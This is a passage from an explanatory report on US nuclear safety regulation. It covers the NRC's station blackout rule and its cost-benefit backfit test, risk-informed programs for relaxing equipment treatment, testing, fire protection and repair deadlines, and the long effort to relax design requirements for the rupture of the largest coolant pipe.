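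The owner then checks whether the plant can last that long. The batteries must have enough charge, the tanks must hold enough water, and equipment must keep working without ventilation. Seals on the coolant pumps also lose their cooling in a blackout, so the owner has to show they won't leak too much water. If the plant falls short, the owner can add batteries or water, or install another power source that is independent of the grid and the emergency generators. If tests show that this source can supply the plant within 10 minutes, the owner does not have to do the coping analysis.

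### The backfit test

The NRC calls a new requirement on an existing plant a backfit. Under the backfit rule, section 50.109, it can generally impose one only if an analysis shows that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The cost test does not apply to changes that the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection or that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements. A federal appeals court threw out the 1985 version of the rule because the rule did not make clear whether the NRC could consider costs in deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version in June 1988, two weeks before the blackout rule.

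The blackout rule had to pass the test as an improvement beyond adequate protection. In the supporting analysis, *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout*, Rubin estimated that the rule would lower the average CDF by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Over the remaining 25 years of 100 reactors' lives, this would avert about 145,000 person-rem of public radiation exposure. Person-rem is a unit of collective dose, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem receive 1,000 person-rem in total. The rule would cost $61.5 million, or about $425 per person-rem averted. It passed comfortably because Rubin valued each averted person-rem at $1,000.

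The test was harder for individual plants to pass. On these averages, the rule averts 1,450 person-rem at each reactor. At the low end, an owner who spent $350,000 on analysis, procedures and training would need to lower the CDF by about 6 × 10⁻⁶ to break even. At the high end, an owner who spent $4 million would need a reduction of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which only plants with a very high blackout risk could achieve. The sliding scale of hours follows from this because it puts most of the cost on the plants with the most risk to remove.

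Rubin rejected the simpler options partly because requiring every plant to withstand a 4-hour loss of power would have left some at high risk, while requiring 8 hours would have made some spend money for little benefit. Requiring the riskiest plants to add a generator or another cooling system would have cost $10 to $30 million each and still left them exposed to shared failures among their generators.

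The industry offered a voluntary program instead, with better procedures and changes at plants that would fall into the 8-hour group. Rubin estimated that a rule going beyond this program would avert another 61,000 person-rem for $42 million, or about $700 per person-rem, and so was still worthwhile. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, the NRC took more than a decade to overcome the industry's objections. The backfit test gave those objections a formal basis, and there was no comparable obstacle to removing a requirement.

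### What the blackout rule achieved

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (W. S. Raughley, 2003) compared the staff's 1988 predictions with what happened.

| | Predicted | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average CDF from blackout before the rule | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | (same estimate) |
| Average after the rule | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reduction | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reactors at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more after the rule | 5 of 100 | 1 of 108 |
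| Cost | $61.5 million | $237 million |

Before the rule, staff had put 23 of 100 reactors at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more.

The 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ reduction is the difference between NRC estimates from around 1985 and plant owners' own PRAs from the early 1990s. Eight plants' PRAs appear to have understated how often the plant lost grid power, by factors of 2 to 39. Losses of grid power also became rarer for reasons that had little to do with the rule, so the reduction is not a clean measure of the rule's effect.

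Better evidence comes from plants where the owner ran the same PRA with and without a change. At Arkansas Nuclear One, adding a generator lowered total CDF by 23 to 36 percent at one reactor and 43 to 47 percent at the other. At Monticello in Minnesota, switching off unneeded equipment to conserve the batteries lowered total CDF by 17 percent.

Hurricane Andrew tested the rule at Turkey Point in Florida in August 1992. The plant's two reactors had shared two safety-related generators, and the plant had added two more because of the rule. Water damage from the storm put the site's five other generators out of use. About three and a half days in, one of the original two tripped and stayed off for two and a half hours. Without the new generators, the other original one would have had to supply the plant's whole load of about 3,400 kilowatts, 19 percent above its rating, and would most likely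 have failed.

Turkey Point also shows a limit of the rule. Restoring the grid after a hurricane can take days, but the rule gave every plant a blackout duration of 4 or 8 hours. Where several reactors share a site, a backup power source may only need to handle a blackout at one of them. After Fukushima, the NRC wrote a separate rule for longer outages and for blackouts that affect a whole site.

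The cost was almost four times the prediction because owners installed 19 extra power sources, which made up about $174 million of it. The rule didn't require most plants to add one, but many owners did so partly because it could persuade the NRC to let them repair their main generators while the reactor was running. The NRC extended the permitted outage at North Anna in Virginia from 3 days to 14. Raughley valued this flexibility at $50 million and subtracted it, which left $187 million, or about $1,050 per person-rem, slightly worse than Rubin's break-even value of $1,000. An earlier staff calculation, using a different method, had put the average at $4,750. The NRC called the cost reasonable, which seems fair for the procedures, training and smaller modifications, but is harder to judge for the extra power sources, since owners bought them partly for their own convenience.

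The longer outages also offset some of the gain. Of 44 reactors whose owners had promised 97.5 percent reliable generators, about 36 met the target when maintenance time was excluded, but only 8 did when maintenance with the reactor running was counted. At about 60 reactors, a drop in generator reliability from 97.5 to 95 percent could add 10⁻⁵ or more to the CDF. An increase of 10⁻⁵ is a third of the average reduction credited to the rule.

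### Why the NRC didn't write a number

One reason is that nobody could have verified compliance with a reliability target, whereas an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a plant has a second scram system. In 1984 the commissioners stressed how hard it is to measure the reliability of a system designed almost never to fail. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a scram system fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. All Westinghouse reactors together had about 5,200 demands between 1984 and 1995, and at that rate they would need roughly 700 years to reach 300,000.

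Even the generators' reliability targets, which are far easier to test, were hard to verify. A generator that fails one time in ten has a 39 percent chance of failing at most once in 20 tests, and so of appearing at least 95 percent reliable. The ACRS persuaded staff that the industry's warning thresholds for generator failures could not be used to show that a plant was meeting its target. NRC inspection documents still instructed inspectors to use them that way until the 2003 evaluation prompted a correction. At two plants, the owner's reliability figures from recent tests and demands were 5 to 7 percentage points higher than an NRC-sponsored estimate of how the generators performed under conditions like those in a real emergency.

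Cost was another reason, since a limit of 10⁻⁵ for ATWS would have put plants from three of the four manufacturers in violation, by the staff's figures. A limit on CDF would also have required every owner to maintain a PRA good enough to enforce it, which few had in the 1980s. Rubin used the estimates to identify which plant features mattered most, then set the requirements using engineering judgment.

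A plant can keep complying with a fixed rule while its risk goes up. Owners have moved to longer fuel cycles and higher power, which can lengthen the period when a failed scram in a pressurized-water reactor would push the pressure too high. Section 50.62 doesn't limit that period, so an owner could install all the required equipment and still lose part of the protection that NRC staff had assumed.

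### Rules for one kind of reactor

Requiring specific equipment also ties a rule to the designs it was written for. A reactor cooled by gas or molten salt has no boiling-water recirculation pumps to trip, and both rules are written to apply only to light-water plants.

The ACRS raised this problem in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July 24 letter to the NRC's chairman. According to a draft guide issued with the proposed rules, a plant that complies with the existing reactor regulations inherently has adequate defense in depth. The committee agreed for large light-water reactors. It called the ATWS and blackout rules "meaningful regulatory guardrails", but noted that they reflect that technology's weaknesses and operating experience. For new designs, which may have unfamiliar coolants, passive safety systems and little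 operating history, the committee wrote that evaluating the same two accidents is necessary but "may not be obviously sufficient".

The letter gives an example of what could go wrong. In some microreactors, a sudden increase in the chain reaction without a scram could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. Draft guidance on choosing sites did not make clear whether applicants had to include such an event when they calculated the worst release. The committee supported the proposed rules overall, but suggested that staff specify when compliance ensures adequate defense in depth and write guidance on assessing defense in depth separately for designs where it does not.

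## Which fixed requirements can operating plants relax on risk grounds?

The rules on failed shutdowns and station blackout added requirements for plants, but since the 1990s the NRC has also approved several standing programs that let owners use PRA to relax requirements. The NRC approves a program's method once and the owner can apply it repeatedly, while one-off requests like the generator extension each need a new review.

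Most of these programs do not change the required safety function. An emergency pump must still deliver the same flow after the same design-basis accident. The owner gets more flexibility on the prescriptive requirements for how strictly to control the pump's purchase, how often to test it, and how long the reactor may run while it is broken.

### Safety-related equipment that hardly matters

Safety-related equipment is subject to what the NRC calls special treatment. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* (2018) defines this as requirements beyond normal industrial practice that give more assurance that equipment will work in conditions such as an earthquake or a harsh environment. A replacement valve, for example, must come from a supplier with an approved quality program, and someone has to show that the valve would survive accident conditions and keep the records.

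The list of safety-related equipment is based on the design-basis accidents, so it includes items that contribute almost nothing to the estimated risk and omits some that matter. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, ranked its equipment by risk and asked to drop special treatment for the safety-related items that ranked lowest. In August 2001 the NRC exempted those items from many of the special treatment requirements. In its regulatory analysis, the NRC considered letting other owners seek exemptions too, but instead adopted a general rule, section 50.69, in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004).

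The current text, in the eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, sorts equipment into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

| | Performs a safety-significant function | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-related | RISC-1: existing requirements stay | RISC-3: most special treatment ends |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: the owner must monitor it and report failures | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice |

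To use the rule, an owner needs a peer-reviewed PRA that covers at least the accidents that start inside the plant at full power. Under the industry's guideline, an item is safety-significant if more than 0.5 percent of the core damage frequency (CDF) comes from accidents that involve its failure, or if certain failure of the item would more than double the CDF.

In the earlier example, losing one emergency generator raised the CDF by 10⁻⁴. That increase would triple the total at a plant with the median CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the generator is safety-significant. A valve at the same plant ranks low on both measures if accidents involving its failure add up to 10⁻⁷ a year, or 0.2 percent of the CDF, and its certain failure would raise the CDF to 6 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 1.2.

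A panel of specialists in PRA, safety analysis, operations and engineering assigns the final categories. It must consider fires, earthquakes and shutdown even if the PRA omits them, because a PRA without a fire model will rank a valve low if it matters only in a fire. The owner must categorize whole systems, so it can't pick only the items that would get relief.

The owner must also show that lighter treatment would raise the CDF and the large early release frequency (LERF) by only small amounts. Nobody knows how much more often a valve fails without special treatment, so under the guideline owners assume that all the low-ranked items fail at least three times as often. If those items contribute 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year through accidents that require only one of them to fail, tripling the failure rate adds 10⁻⁶ a year. If two must fail, the contribution grows ninefold, an increase of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

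For RISC-3 items, the owner can then drop the federal quality assurance rules, the formal proof that equipment survives accident conditions, much of the prescribed testing, and reports to the NRC when an item fails. The owner must still inspect, test and repair each item, and ensure with "reasonable confidence" that it can perform its safety-related function under design-basis conditions. This is a weaker standard than the "reasonable assurance" the NRC needs to grant a license. The deterministic requirement therefore stays, but the owner needs less proof that the plant meets it.

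As with the monthly generator tests, it would take a long time to learn from monitoring that the lighter treatment was a mistake. The owner must compare failure data with the assumed rates at least once every two refueling outages, or about every four years. Suppose a plant tests 200 low-ranked valves every two years, and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a failure. Over four years, the chance of at least one failure is about 33 percent. If the failure rate tripled, that chance would be about 70 percent, so one failure would be only weak evidence that the rate had risen. Pooling the records of many plants would help, but owners no longer have to report these failures.

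RISC-2 adds requirements rather than relaxing them. An owner who finds that an ordinary pump is important to safety has to monitor it, even though the deterministic analysis doesn't rely on it.

### Leak tests, welds and routine tests

Three other programs reduce how often, or how much, an owner has to check equipment.

| Fixed requirement | What the owner may do instead | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
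| Pressurize the whole containment and measure its leakage three times in 10 years | Test once in 10 years, or once in 15, after good results | The maximum leak rate, and separate local tests of valves and openings |
| Examine a quarter of the welds in the main coolant piping every 10 years | Examine a quarter of the high-risk welds, a tenth of the medium-risk welds and none of the low-risk ones | The 10-year cycle, and leak checks of all the piping |
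| Test pumps, valves and generators at intervals written into the license | Move the intervals into a program that the owner controls, and lengthen them if the PRA supports it | The test method and the result the equipment must achieve |

The containment test shows how the risk argument works. A longer interval doesn't make a leak more likely to start, but it leaves an existing leak unnoticed for longer. Suppose that with three tests in 10 years there is a 0.2 percent chance that the containment has a large undetected leak. With one test in 15 years, a leak would last about 4.5 times as long before anyone found it, so the chance would be 0.9 percent. At a plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the difference adds:

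5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.007 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Testing the whole containment building less often raises only LERF, since a leaky containment does not damage the core. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174 the increase is small, so the owner also has to show that total LERF is below 10⁻⁵. The NRC had concluded that test intervals of up to 20 years would add an imperceptible amount of risk, largely because local tests already find most leaks. Section 50.69, however, exempts some RISC-3 valves and openings from local tests, mainly those an inch or less across. Each relaxation is minor, but the case for testing the whole building less often depends on the local tests, so an owner using both should assess them together.

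For piping, analysts rank each stretch by the chance that a break there would damage the core, and by whether a known mechanism, such as corrosion or repeated heating and cooling, attacks the metal. Inspectors then spend less time in radioactive areas looking at welds that are unlikely to crack. But analysts can underrate a weld if they overlook a mechanism that attacks it. In October 2000, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found a crack all the way through a weld in one of the largest coolant pipes. The cause was corrosion, which few engineers had expected in that type of weld. The NRC later required inspections of such welds whatever their risk rank.

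All operating American reactors had permission to control their own test intervals by the early 2020s, which makes that program the most widely adopted.

### Fire protection

The NRC wrote Appendix R, one of its most prescriptive rules, in 1980 after the Browns Ferry fire. It requires that equipment that can shut the reactor down survive a fire anywhere in the plant. Where cables for redundant systems run through the same area, the owner must put a three-hour fire barrier between them. A one-hour barrier or a 20-foot gap with nothing combustible in it is also enough if the area has detectors and automatic suppression.

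Many plants already had their cables in place and could not easily meet these distances. Some installed fire wraps that later raised safety concerns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined plants' extended use of compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes such as patrols that look for fires.

In 2004 the NRC added section 50.48(c), an alternative that lets an owner follow Standard 805 of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA 805). According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection*, the owner sends a letter of intent and has up to three years to assess the plant. For each possible violation of the old rules, the owner either modifies the plant to comply or shows by analysis that the risk is acceptably low. The NRC then reviews the result as a license amendment.

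Suppose cables for two redundant systems run 12 feet apart instead of 20. A fire starts in the room once in 1,000 years, 4 percent of such fires damage both sets of cables, and the crew then fails half the time to cool the core with other equipment. The frequency of core damage is:

0.001 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year

If full separation would have prevented nearly all of this risk, the violation adds about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), which is more than staff would normally accept. The owner could move the cables or install sensitive detectors. If the detectors let the crew put out four of every five such fires in time, the increase would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁶, which staff could accept if the plant's total CDF were below 10⁻⁴.

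Some plants had trouble meeting the benchmark for total risk. At many plants the new fire PRAs put the risk from fire as high as the risk from all equipment failures and pipe breaks combined. If a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year from internal causes and its fire PRA adds 8 × 10⁻⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ exceeds the benchmark, and the owner has to reduce the risk before staff will accept more than a very small increase. Some of the calculated fire risk came from pessimistic modeling, which an owner could remove with more analysis instead of more hardware.

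Owners did both. GAO saw examples of modifications when it visited two plants in transition. Progress Energy, whose Harris plant in North Carolina was one of the two pilots, installed a system that detects a developing fire early enough for the crew to act. Nuclear Engineering International reported that it was the first large-scale use of such a system at a commercial nuclear plant. *Implementing the NFPA 805 Process*, by technical reviewers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that owners differed in the modifications they made, the detail of their fire models, and how many recovery actions by operators they counted on. A plant that relies on many recovery actions can reach an acceptable risk estimate with little new hardware, but that estimate is harder to trust because it depends on predicting what people will do during a fire.

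After the transition, an owner can approve its own changes to the fire program if each adds less than 10⁻⁷ to the CDF and 10⁻⁸ to LERF. These limits are a tenth of those that Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets for a "very small" increase. In 2006 the NRC told owners who had not yet made the transition to apply for a license amendment each time they wanted to judge a change by risk, because staff had not yet approved their methods. Every plant must still keep one path to a safe shutdown free of fire damage, and an owner needs the NRC's permission to depart from basic elements such as the fire brigade and the water supply.

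The NRC began the pilots in August 2005, and by March 2009 the owners of 51 reactors, about half the fleet at the time, had sent letters of intent. Approval was slow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When NOT Ready* complained that the owner of Diablo Canyon in California was still waiting nearly eight and a half years after announcing the transition. The group argued that delays also left the public exposed to the risk that the transition's extensive modifications were meant to remove. The objection is fair, and it applies to any program that identifies a weakness and leaves the repair for later.

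### How long can a pump stay broken?

A reactor's license includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working and set a deadline, called a completion time, for restoring any item that is not working. The deadline is typically 72 hours, according to the NRC staff's review of the industry's method for extending it. If the owner misses the deadline, the reactor has to shut down.

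The NRC generally suspends the single-failure criterion while one of two redundant pumps is out of service, so the deadline for restoring the pump limits how long a plant can run without that protection.

Under the risk-informed program, the owner can replace the fixed deadline with one calculated from the PRA. Bob Tjader, who coordinated the NRC's review, told the ACRS that the program was probably the most aggressive of the technical specification initiatives and would have the greatest effect on plant operations. South Texas became the first plant to use it, in 2007.

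According to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the template for approving the program at each plant, one outage may add no more than 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. The PRA gives the increase in CDF while the equipment is out, so the allowed time is:

allowed days = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (increase in CDF per year) × 365

| Increase in CDF with the pump out, per year | Calculated time | Time the owner may use |
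| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 days | 4.6 days |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 days | 18 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 73 days | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 years | 30 days |

The 30-day cap is a deterministic limit on a probabilistic result. It applies whenever the increase in CDF is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and without it an owner could run a plant for years without a pump that the license requires. The cap also limits the harm from errors in the PRA. For example, the true increase for the last pump in the table might be 10⁻⁴ because the analysts missed an accident in which the pump is essential. Thirty days without the pump would then add about 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, and ten years would add 10⁻³. The cap shortens the allowed outage most for equipment that appears nearly worthless in the PRA, where a missing accident would be most misleading.

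An owner also has to respect these limits:

- The probability of a large early release may rise by no more than 10⁻⁶ per outage. If the pump's absence raises LERF by 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, that allows 9 days, even if the CDF calculation allows 18.
- The owner may not voluntarily put the plant in a state where the CDF exceeds 10⁻³ a year or LERF exceeds 10⁻⁴.
- Once the added probability reaches a tenth of either per-outage limit, or if the owner expects it to, the owner must take protective measures, such as postponing other maintenance.
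- If both pumps fail, so that the system can't do its job at all, the owner may not use the calculation. The original fixed deadline applies.
- The program as a whole may add no more than 10⁻⁵ a year to the CDF and 10⁻⁶ to LERF, so one outage that uses its full allowance uses up the whole year's.

The ceiling on CDF keeps the increase during a planned repair below 10⁻³ per year, so the core damage formula always gives at least 3.65 days. The LERF limits give the same minimum. For planned repairs, the program can therefore lengthen a 72-hour deadline but never shorten it.

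When the plant's condition changes, the owner must recalculate the allowed time within 12 hours, or sooner if the fixed deadline is shorter. Suppose a pump whose outage raises the CDF by 2 × 10⁻⁴ has been out for 5 days when a generator fails, and the two outages together raise the CDF by 8 × 10⁻⁴. The first 5 days used 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowance. The remaining 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ lasts another 3.3 days, so the total allowed time falls from 18 days to about 8.

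In the earlier generator example, the planned overhaul would get 36 days, cut to 30, while a breakdown with a cause that the other generator might share would get about 6. If the owner has not finished checking for a shared defect when the fixed deadline passes, it can either use the higher failure probability in the calculation or keep the original one and take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment. The second option could let the owner run several times longer with a generator that may be defective. Its safety depends on how well the measures work, which no one is required to calculate.

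Palo Verde's owner would still have needed the NRC's permission for the disputed 62-day repair of its broken generator, because the program caps repairs at half that time.

### Qualifying, and what inspectors found

The programs require different amounts of analysis. An owner can start using section 50.69 with a PRA of internal events alone, but the completion-time program also requires coverage of fires, internal floods, and, through either a model or a pessimistic estimate, earthquakes and other external events. The PRA must match the plant as built and operated. The owner must use methods the NRC has accepted, train the staff who run the calculations, and test the software after every update. The fire model is probably the largest expense, and an owner who has built one for NFPA 805 can reuse it for completion times. Jeff Ertman, Progress Energy's fire protection supervisor, told Nuclear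 Engineering International that the company saw the transition to NFPA 805 as the most direct and cost-effective way to get stable fire regulation. By then, Progress Energy and the other pilot, Duke Energy, had held more than 30 meetings with the NRC.

By September 2025, the NRC had approved 67 of 73 applications to use section 50.69 and 65 of 71 to use risk-informed completion times, counting each reactor separately, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The rest were still under review. About 95 reactors operate in the United States, so roughly seven in ten had approval for each program. Plants were slow to adopt section 50.69 at first, and the count starts in 2014, ten years after the rule. NRC staff said at a commission meeting that the agency had approved nearly 200 transitions to all such programs. They credited the programs with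 lower radiation doses for workers, plant modifications that improved safety, and timely maintenance without a shutdown.

The NRC announced a standard application for completion times in 2012. In November 2016, staff suspended approvals under it because of concerns they had found while reviewing plant owners' requests. The industry submitted a revised version in July 2018. The template for approving that version excludes every case in which a system has lost its safety function.

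Other problems appeared after approval. In February 2025 the NRC warned owners that the wording of some programs for repairing and replacing less important piping did not match the method it had approved, a separate risk-informed one called Code Case N-752. The NRC also reminded owners that federal quality assurance rules still applied to that piping in a risk-informed form, which suggests that some had read the relief too broadly. Staff later reported that new requests had improved.

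Under the NRC's 2021 inspection procedure for section 50.69, inspectors check whether owners monitor the safety-significant items and use failure data on the RISC-3 items to adjust the categories. Under guidance that the NRC issued in April 2026, inspectors treat an error in an owner's risk calculation as minor if the actual risk was no higher than calculated, or if correcting the error would not have put the plant in a higher risk category or called for more protective measures. For example, if an owner calculated that a repair added 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage and the correct figure was 9 × 10⁻⁷, the threefold error would count as minor because both figures are below the 10⁻⁶ at which protective measures begin. That is reasonable for a single repair, but an owner whose model is wrong by a factor of three will make the same error in every calculation, including those near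 the limit.

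## Should a plant still be designed for the rupture of its largest pipe?

Programs such as risk-informed completion times change how owners look after safety equipment, but not which accidents the equipment must handle. For more than twenty years the NRC has tried to relax the requirements for one of these accidents, the sudden and complete severing of the largest coolant pipe, which engineers call a double-ended guillotine break. No commercial reactor has ever had one, but owners must still show that the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) could cope with it.

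### Why the largest pipe

When the Atomic Energy Commission chose this accident, engineers knew little about how cracks grow in pipes and had almost no operating experience. They reasoned that a plant able to survive the worst imaginable break could survive any real one. Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* that regulators first used the break to size containments and later applied it to emergency cooling. Their report, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the Department of Energy, recommends dropping the requirement.

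The assumed rupture of the largest pipe largely determines how much water a plant stores for emergencies, how much its pumps must deliver and how big its emergency generators are. It can also limit the reactor's power. Weaver and colleagues report that in a typical large pressurized-water reactor, the calculated cladding temperature peaks at 1,870 °F after the largest break and at 1,167 °F after a small one. The limit is 2,200 °F. Raising the power makes the fuel hotter at the start and increases the decay heat, so the temperature after the largest break reaches the limit first. Where this limits a plant's power, relaxing the analysis could let the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor raise its output by 5 percent. Weaver and colleagues value that increase at about $20 million a year, or $212 million over 20 years after discounting.

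Their estimates of construction costs are rougher, at hundreds of millions of dollars for a new plant, much of it for shields against the jet from a broken pipe and steel restraints that keep the pipe from whipping around. But the NRC already lets many owners do without that hardware. It amended Criterion 4 in 1987 to allow an argument called leak-before-break, in which the owner shows that a crack in a tough steel pipe would leak enough to be noticed long before the pipe broke. It has since accepted the argument for the main coolant pipes of nearly every American pressurized-water reactor.

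The NRC has not accepted leak-before-break for emergency cooling or containment design. At most pressurized-water plants, the owner may assume that the main pipes will leak before they break when deciding on restraints, but must assume that they break suddenly when sizing the emergency cooling pumps. The difference makes sense because the pumps would also help after a large opening that had nothing to do with a slowly growing crack, whereas the restraints protect only against a broken pipe.

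### What an empty record proves

The main evidence for dropping the requirement is that reactors worldwide have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years without such a break. That record is too short to show that these breaks are rarer than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the cutoff the NRC has used in trying to relax the rule. If they happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 20,000 would still be about 14 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only frequencies above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is 15 times the cutoff.

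Weaver and colleagues therefore also cite models of crack growth, which put the frequency of a guillotine break caused directly by a crack at between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³ per reactor-year. Older studies put the frequency of breaks caused by earthquakes at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, at least 100,000 times higher. Weaver and colleagues think the earthquake figures are too pessimistic, and point out that reactors have been through earthquakes stronger than they were designed for without such a break. Even so, the crack models barely affect the total frequency, because other causes account for nearly all of it.

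Large pipes other than the main coolant pipes have broken in nuclear plants. An 18-inch feedwater pipe burst at Surry in 1986 and killed four workers, and a 22-inch pipe burst at the Mihama plant in Japan in 2004 and killed five. In both cases flowing water had gradually thinned the carbon steel, and proper inspection could have caught it. The main coolant pipes are made of tougher metal that resists corrosion better, so these accidents are poor evidence of how often a main pipe would break, but they do suggest that keeping breaks rare depends on inspecting the pipes.

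### Asking experts how often pipes break

The NRC could not get the frequencies from the accident record, so it used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments when data and models are insufficient. It published a draft of the results in 2005 and the final version, NUREG-1829, in 2008. The expert panel estimated how often openings of different sizes would occur in typical American reactors because of gradual damage to the metal, such as corrosion and fatigue. The panel did not consider earthquakes, dropped loads or newer designs such as the AP1000.

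The method of combining the experts' answers affected the estimated break frequencies. Suppose one expert puts the frequency of a break at 10⁻⁴ a year and another at 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the higher estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 10⁻⁵. With the arithmetic mean, a break has to be larger before its estimated frequency falls below a given cutoff.

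The NRC looked for the size of opening at which the frequency falls to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a tenth of the benchmark for core damage frequency (CDF). To allow for uncertainty it used the 95th percentile of the estimates, a deliberately high figure. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009) gives the results:

| | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
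| --- | --- | --- |
| Diameter at 10⁻⁵ per year, geometric mean | About 6 inches | About 13 inches |
| Diameter at 10⁻⁵ per year, arithmetic mean | About 10 inches | About 20 inches |
| Pipe that sets the transition break size | Largest pipe attached to the main coolant loops, usually 10.1 to 11.2 inches inside | Larger of the feedwater and residual heat removal pipes, generally 18 to 24 inches |

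The last row gives the transition break size, above which the less strict analysis would apply. The NRC based it on actual pipes instead of a number from the elicitation because an opening of a given size is more likely to come from a complete break in a pipe of that size than from a partial break in a larger one. In a pressurized-water reactor, the main loop pipes are about 30 inches across and have much thicker walls than the pipes attached to them, so the attached pipes are a natural dividing line.

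The transition break includes flow from only one end of the broken pipe. A guillotine break of a 30-inch pipe opens both ends, which makes a hole 14 to 18 times as large as the transition break, a much bigger difference than the pipe diameters suggest.

Plant owners wanted a smaller cutoff size. The Westinghouse Owners Group argued that a frequency of 10⁻⁵ corresponded to a break of only 3 or 4 inches, but it accepted the NRC's choice because it would still bring substantial benefits. The NRC replied that it had deliberately allowed for uncertainty. It also refused to set a smaller size for the pipes that return cooler water to the reactor, because the elicitation was not detailed enough to show that those pipes break less often.

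### The first attempt

In March 2003 the commissioners told staff to draft a rule with a smaller maximum break. In July 2004 they clarified that breaks above that size would leave the design basis, but plants would have to remain able to cope with every break up to the rupture of the largest pipe. The NRC published a proposal along those lines, section 50.46a, in November 2005.

A year later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advised the commissioners not to issue the rule as drafted, mainly because it wanted more defense in depth against large breaks. In August 2007 the commissioners approved a plan to address the committee's concerns and reduced the added risk the rule would allow.

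The 2005 version would have let an owner's changes add a "small" amount of risk in total, which under Regulatory Guide 1.174 means up to 10⁻⁵ a year to the CDF. But breaks above the transition size were themselves supposed to happen no more than about 10⁻⁵ times a year. An owner could have given up all protection against them, so that every such break damaged the core, and the increase would have been:

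10⁻⁵ × 1 = 10⁻⁵ per year

The risk test would have allowed any loss of protection against large breaks, because the breaks are so rare. The commissioners lowered the limit to a "very small" increase in core damage frequency, 10⁻⁶ a year. If large breaks have a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, a change can then raise the probability that such a break leads to core damage by at most 10 percentage points.

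The NRC published a revised proposal in August 2009. It required that the plant's own generators be able to power the equipment needed after a large break, though the crew could connect that equipment by hand if necessary. It also limited how long a plant could run when its owner could not show that it would survive such a break. For example, an owner might raise a reactor's power so far that it would need both low-pressure pumping systems after the largest break. If one system was out for maintenance, the plant could stay at the higher power for only 14 days.

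That figure came from two guidelines, neither of which quite fitted. The NRC's older practice was to ignore external hazards less likely than 10⁻⁷ a year. Applied to an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵, that allows:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ × 365 ≈ 4 days per year

The agency's guideline for equipment outages gave a limit of about 18 days. Staff settled on 14 as long enough for routine maintenance. The calculation showed that the limit should be days rather than months, and staff used judgment to choose the exact number.

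Industry complained that the rule would be too much work. Five owners said they would not use the 2005 version, which required a risk evaluation of every later change to the plant, including changes unrelated to pipe breaks. The 2009 version required the evaluation only for changes that the new analysis made possible.

Owners also objected that they could lose the benefit later. If new evidence showed that large breaks were more likely than the experts had thought, the NRC could raise the transition size, and owners would have to undo or compensate for their changes without the protection of the backfit rule. Commenters asked for criteria that would trigger such a revision. The NRC answered that it had tried to write some but could not make them clear enough to be useful. An owner planning to spend heavily on a power increase had reason to worry about that, but the alternative was to make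 a relaxation permanent even though it was based on an estimate that might change.

Staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2010. It never became a rule.

### Why fuel brought the rule back

Plant owners now want to use uranium enriched more highly than usual and leave it in the reactor longer. Fuel used for a long time tends to crumble when it overheats. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the pressure around the rods drops, the hot cladding can balloon and burst, and fuel fragments can escape through the hole.

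In 2006 researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a piece of a fuel rod that had produced 91.5 gigawatt-days of energy per metric ton of uranium. More than 40 percent of its fuel turned nearly to powder, and a large amount escaped. In tests at Argonne National Laboratory, rods that had reached up to 64 gigawatt-days per ton lost only about one pellet's worth of fuel. The American limit is an average of 62 along the most heavily used rod, and the NRC concluded in 2008 that this was probably low enough to prevent significant losses.

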